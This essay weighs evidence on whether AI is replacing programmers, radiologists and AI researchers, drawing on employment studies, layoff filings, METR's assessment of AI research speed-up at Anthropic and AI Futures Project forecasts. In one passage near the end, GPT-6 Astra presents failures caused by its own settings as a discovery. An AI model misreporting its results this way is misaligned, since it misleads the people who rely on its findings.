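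The promise in this example applies only to adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and only if the photographs are good. If a photograph is poor, the program has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. An insurer can estimate the cost of mistakes in a task like that far more easily than the cost of letting an AI system redesign a bank's payment software.

The two sides agree about most of the present evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that faster coding alone won't replace engineers, but they don't show that AI couldn't learn the rest of the job. Their point about accountability is partly a recommendation, which firms and governments might not follow.

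### Employment of programmers

If AI were already replacing programmers, employment figures might show it. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used a monthly government survey to track employment in occupations where programming is an important skill. These "coders" include software developers, database administrators and some scientists, and make up about 3.7% of US workers.

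Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of the slowdown could have come from a bad period for technology companies. To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce:

*z* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the growth of that industry's other employment. If 60% of coders worked in an industry growing by 2% and 40% in one growing by 5%, the expected growth would be 3.2%. Relative to this expected growth, coder employment growth slowed by about 3 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Employment in the occupations least exposed to AI generally showed no such change.

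Over three years, the slowdown adds up to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, because many of the people affected would have found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding.

AI may not be responsible for the whole slowdown either. A tax change that took effect in 2022 made software development more expensive for US firms. A statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, though Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI. When they narrowed or broadened the definition of a coder, most estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer distinguishable from zero.

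The figures also can't show whether AI was doing the missing coders' work. Crane and Soto note that a firm that expects AI to replace workers soon may stop hiring before its productivity rises, because hiring people and then dismissing them is expensive. Their data also end around the start of 2026, so they provide little evidence about models released since then.

Young people looking for a first job seem to have been most affected by the change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas measured the share of people entering the labour force who find work within a month. Since November 2023, this share has fallen by more than three percentage points among young entrants to the occupations most exposed to AI, while it has held steady for occupations with little exposure. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people started jobs, so a count of layoffs would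 miss most of the decline.

### What layoffs can and can't show

Since March 2025, New York State's form for legal notices of mass layoffs has included a checkbox asking employers whether "technological innovation or automation" was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. When Narayanan and Kapoor checked with the state's labour department in late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of roughly 25,000 workers in the filings, or about 0.2%.

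Companies may be under-reporting because they find the question ambiguous or fear bad publicity if they tick the box. But in other settings they seem keen to mention AI. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than admitting to money problems. The same employer may therefore blame AI in a press release but leave it out of a legal notice.

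In February 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder said AI had made smaller teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had already demanded cost cuts. Many of Snap's cuts were in a single division rather than among programmers across the company. Narayanan and Kapoor found similar circumstances in every story they examined about software engineering layoffs attributed to AI.

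Surveys suggest that many firms are cutting jobs in anticipation of AI. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey of executives, 39% had made small or moderate cuts for this reason, and others had made large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a Forrester analyst who asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to take over the work. The analyst says that nine times out of ten they don't.

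The absence of layoffs doesn't settle what AI can do either. If an AI system could do everything a firm's engineers do, the firm might still keep them all because the law requires a person to approve each change. Or it might stop hiring and lose 10% of its engineers a year as people leave, which would cut the staff by more than a quarter in three years without any layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite research showing that AI mainly reduces hiring, and call layoffs the wrong signal of AI's effect on productivity. By the same reasoning, the lack of AI layoffs in New York is weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

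### Radiology

AI has been beating people on tests for longer in radiology than in software. Radiologists examine X-rays and other medical scans, which are digital images, and the questions they answer about them have fairly clear right answers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, said "people should stop training radiologists now." The next year, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. According to Mousa, US regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models.

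In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology, and the vacancy rate for radiologists was at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation. Pay matters here because training places limit the number of radiologists, so if hospitals had needed fewer of them, pay might have fallen before employment did.

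Mousa gives three explanations. The models often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, law and insurance discourage hospitals from using them without a doctor, and reading scans is only part of the job.

Models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks partly because they don't transfer well to new settings. A model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data it wasn't trained on. Developers tend to train models on clear images with unambiguous diagnoses, and most models detect only one condition. A radiologist told Mousa about one model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

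Doctors also behave differently when a computer advises them. Early software for finding breast cancer did well in trials, and from 2001 the US government paid doctors extra to use it. In a later study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a separate test, specialists who used such software caught about half of the cancers, while others who read the same images without it caught 68%. Many who used the software seemed to assume that an image was clear if it had no warning.

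Test scores can also be a poor guide to how well human radiologists do their jobs. Mousa cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms. Their accuracy on a standard set of test images had almost no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. A model that outscores a doctor on such a test may therefore not perform better at work.

A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all the interpretation and their other work took as long as before, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans. Demand for scans could grow by that much. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, which made radiologists much faster, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

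Radiology may still be a poor guide to other jobs. Regulators require a licensed doctor to read the scan unless the maker of an AI system can meet a much stricter standard, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. A hospital with a perfect model could therefore still need radiologists. One reader of Mousa's article thinks that these rules matter more than rising demand, and that software developers, who lack such protection, will fare differently. The reader also doubts the 36% figure, because many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

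Mousa accepts that some fields are different. Machines make 94% of decisions about removing content at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. The radiology models were also much narrower than today's general-purpose systems, so their failures in new hospitals are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Hinton's advice was wrong for at least nine years, and an employer who had inferred from the benchmarks that AI would replace radiologists would have been wrong too. But because weak models, strict rules and growing demand coincided, the case can't show how many radiologists would have kept their jobs without the rules. Software is a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that it has few regulatory barriers and has still had no mass layoffs caused by AI, although capable coding agents are much newer than CheXNet.

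### Whether AI can replace AI researchers

AI companies have to judge whether their models could take over the companies' own research, because an AI that can improve AI without people might advance faster than anyone could make it safe. Benchmarks have become less useful for this. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on the model's ability.

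One alternative is to survey workers, as Anthropic did in August 2025 with 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive because of it. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. This suggests that they used Claude regularly but still supervised it. The answers are self-reports from employees of the company that sells Claude, and the models they used are now several generations old.

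Companies also set thresholds in advance. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025 sets one at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A higher one applies when a model can do the research without people. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold when two conditions hold:

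- The company sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast the company makes progress, which is different from whether AI could fill a researcher's role.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, judged that they remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers." METR (2026) examined a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month and published its findings two months later. It considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.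 METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text.

Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's judgements for much of the year. In February, the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early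 warning threshold.

Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, reports that the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic still did not treat the threshold as met in the system card for the 5.2 models. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and describes such decisions as judgement calls that the company makes after gathering a lot of data.

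### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Much of this dispute rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

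The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

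The estimate also depends on benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the doubling in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as progress on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores. If companies have become better at training models for the kinds of task in the index, part of the acceleration may not extend to less clearly defined work. The staffing data and interviews make it less likely that the whole effect is an artifact, but too little of that evidence is public to judge how much less likely.

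### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

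This definition is a limited claim about replacement because it compares AI alone with people alone, and a company can usually have both. If AI alone produced 100 units of progress, the best people without AI produced 90, and the two together produced 130, the definition would be met even though people still added 30 units to what AI produced alone.

The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also requires computing power. For instance, if progress grew with the square root of the staff's effective labour, AI would have to make the staff 2.9 times as productive to have this effect.

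They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in "research taste," the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
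| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that AI can keep improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Their existing model, keeping only the scenarios that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error in measuring one company's progress would therefore shift several of the dates together. If the estimate of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration too, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

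The new forecast can be right only if the old model is also wrong. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Suppose someone trusted that 4%, and an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The report would raise the probability only to about 14%. If the false-report rate were 5% instead of 20%, the probability would rise to 40%. Lifland and colleagues reasonably concluded that their model had missed something, but their preliminary search for the cause reached no firm answer.

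The group had already stopped relying mainly on benchmarks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called METR's time horizon a serviceable guide with huge weaknesses. They didn't know what time horizon an AI system would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. This measure is closer to the outcome they care about, but it relies partly on people's reports of their own speed.

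The main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about research taste, which is a form of deciding. In the median scenario that fits METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher at the company in September 2026. Some direct tests suggest otherwise. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote research papers that reviewers clearly rejected, and GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own settings as a discovery. Those tests involved few tasks and older models than Anthropic was using internally, so they are evidence against the scenario but don't rule it out.

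The forecasters have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November 2026, if METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.
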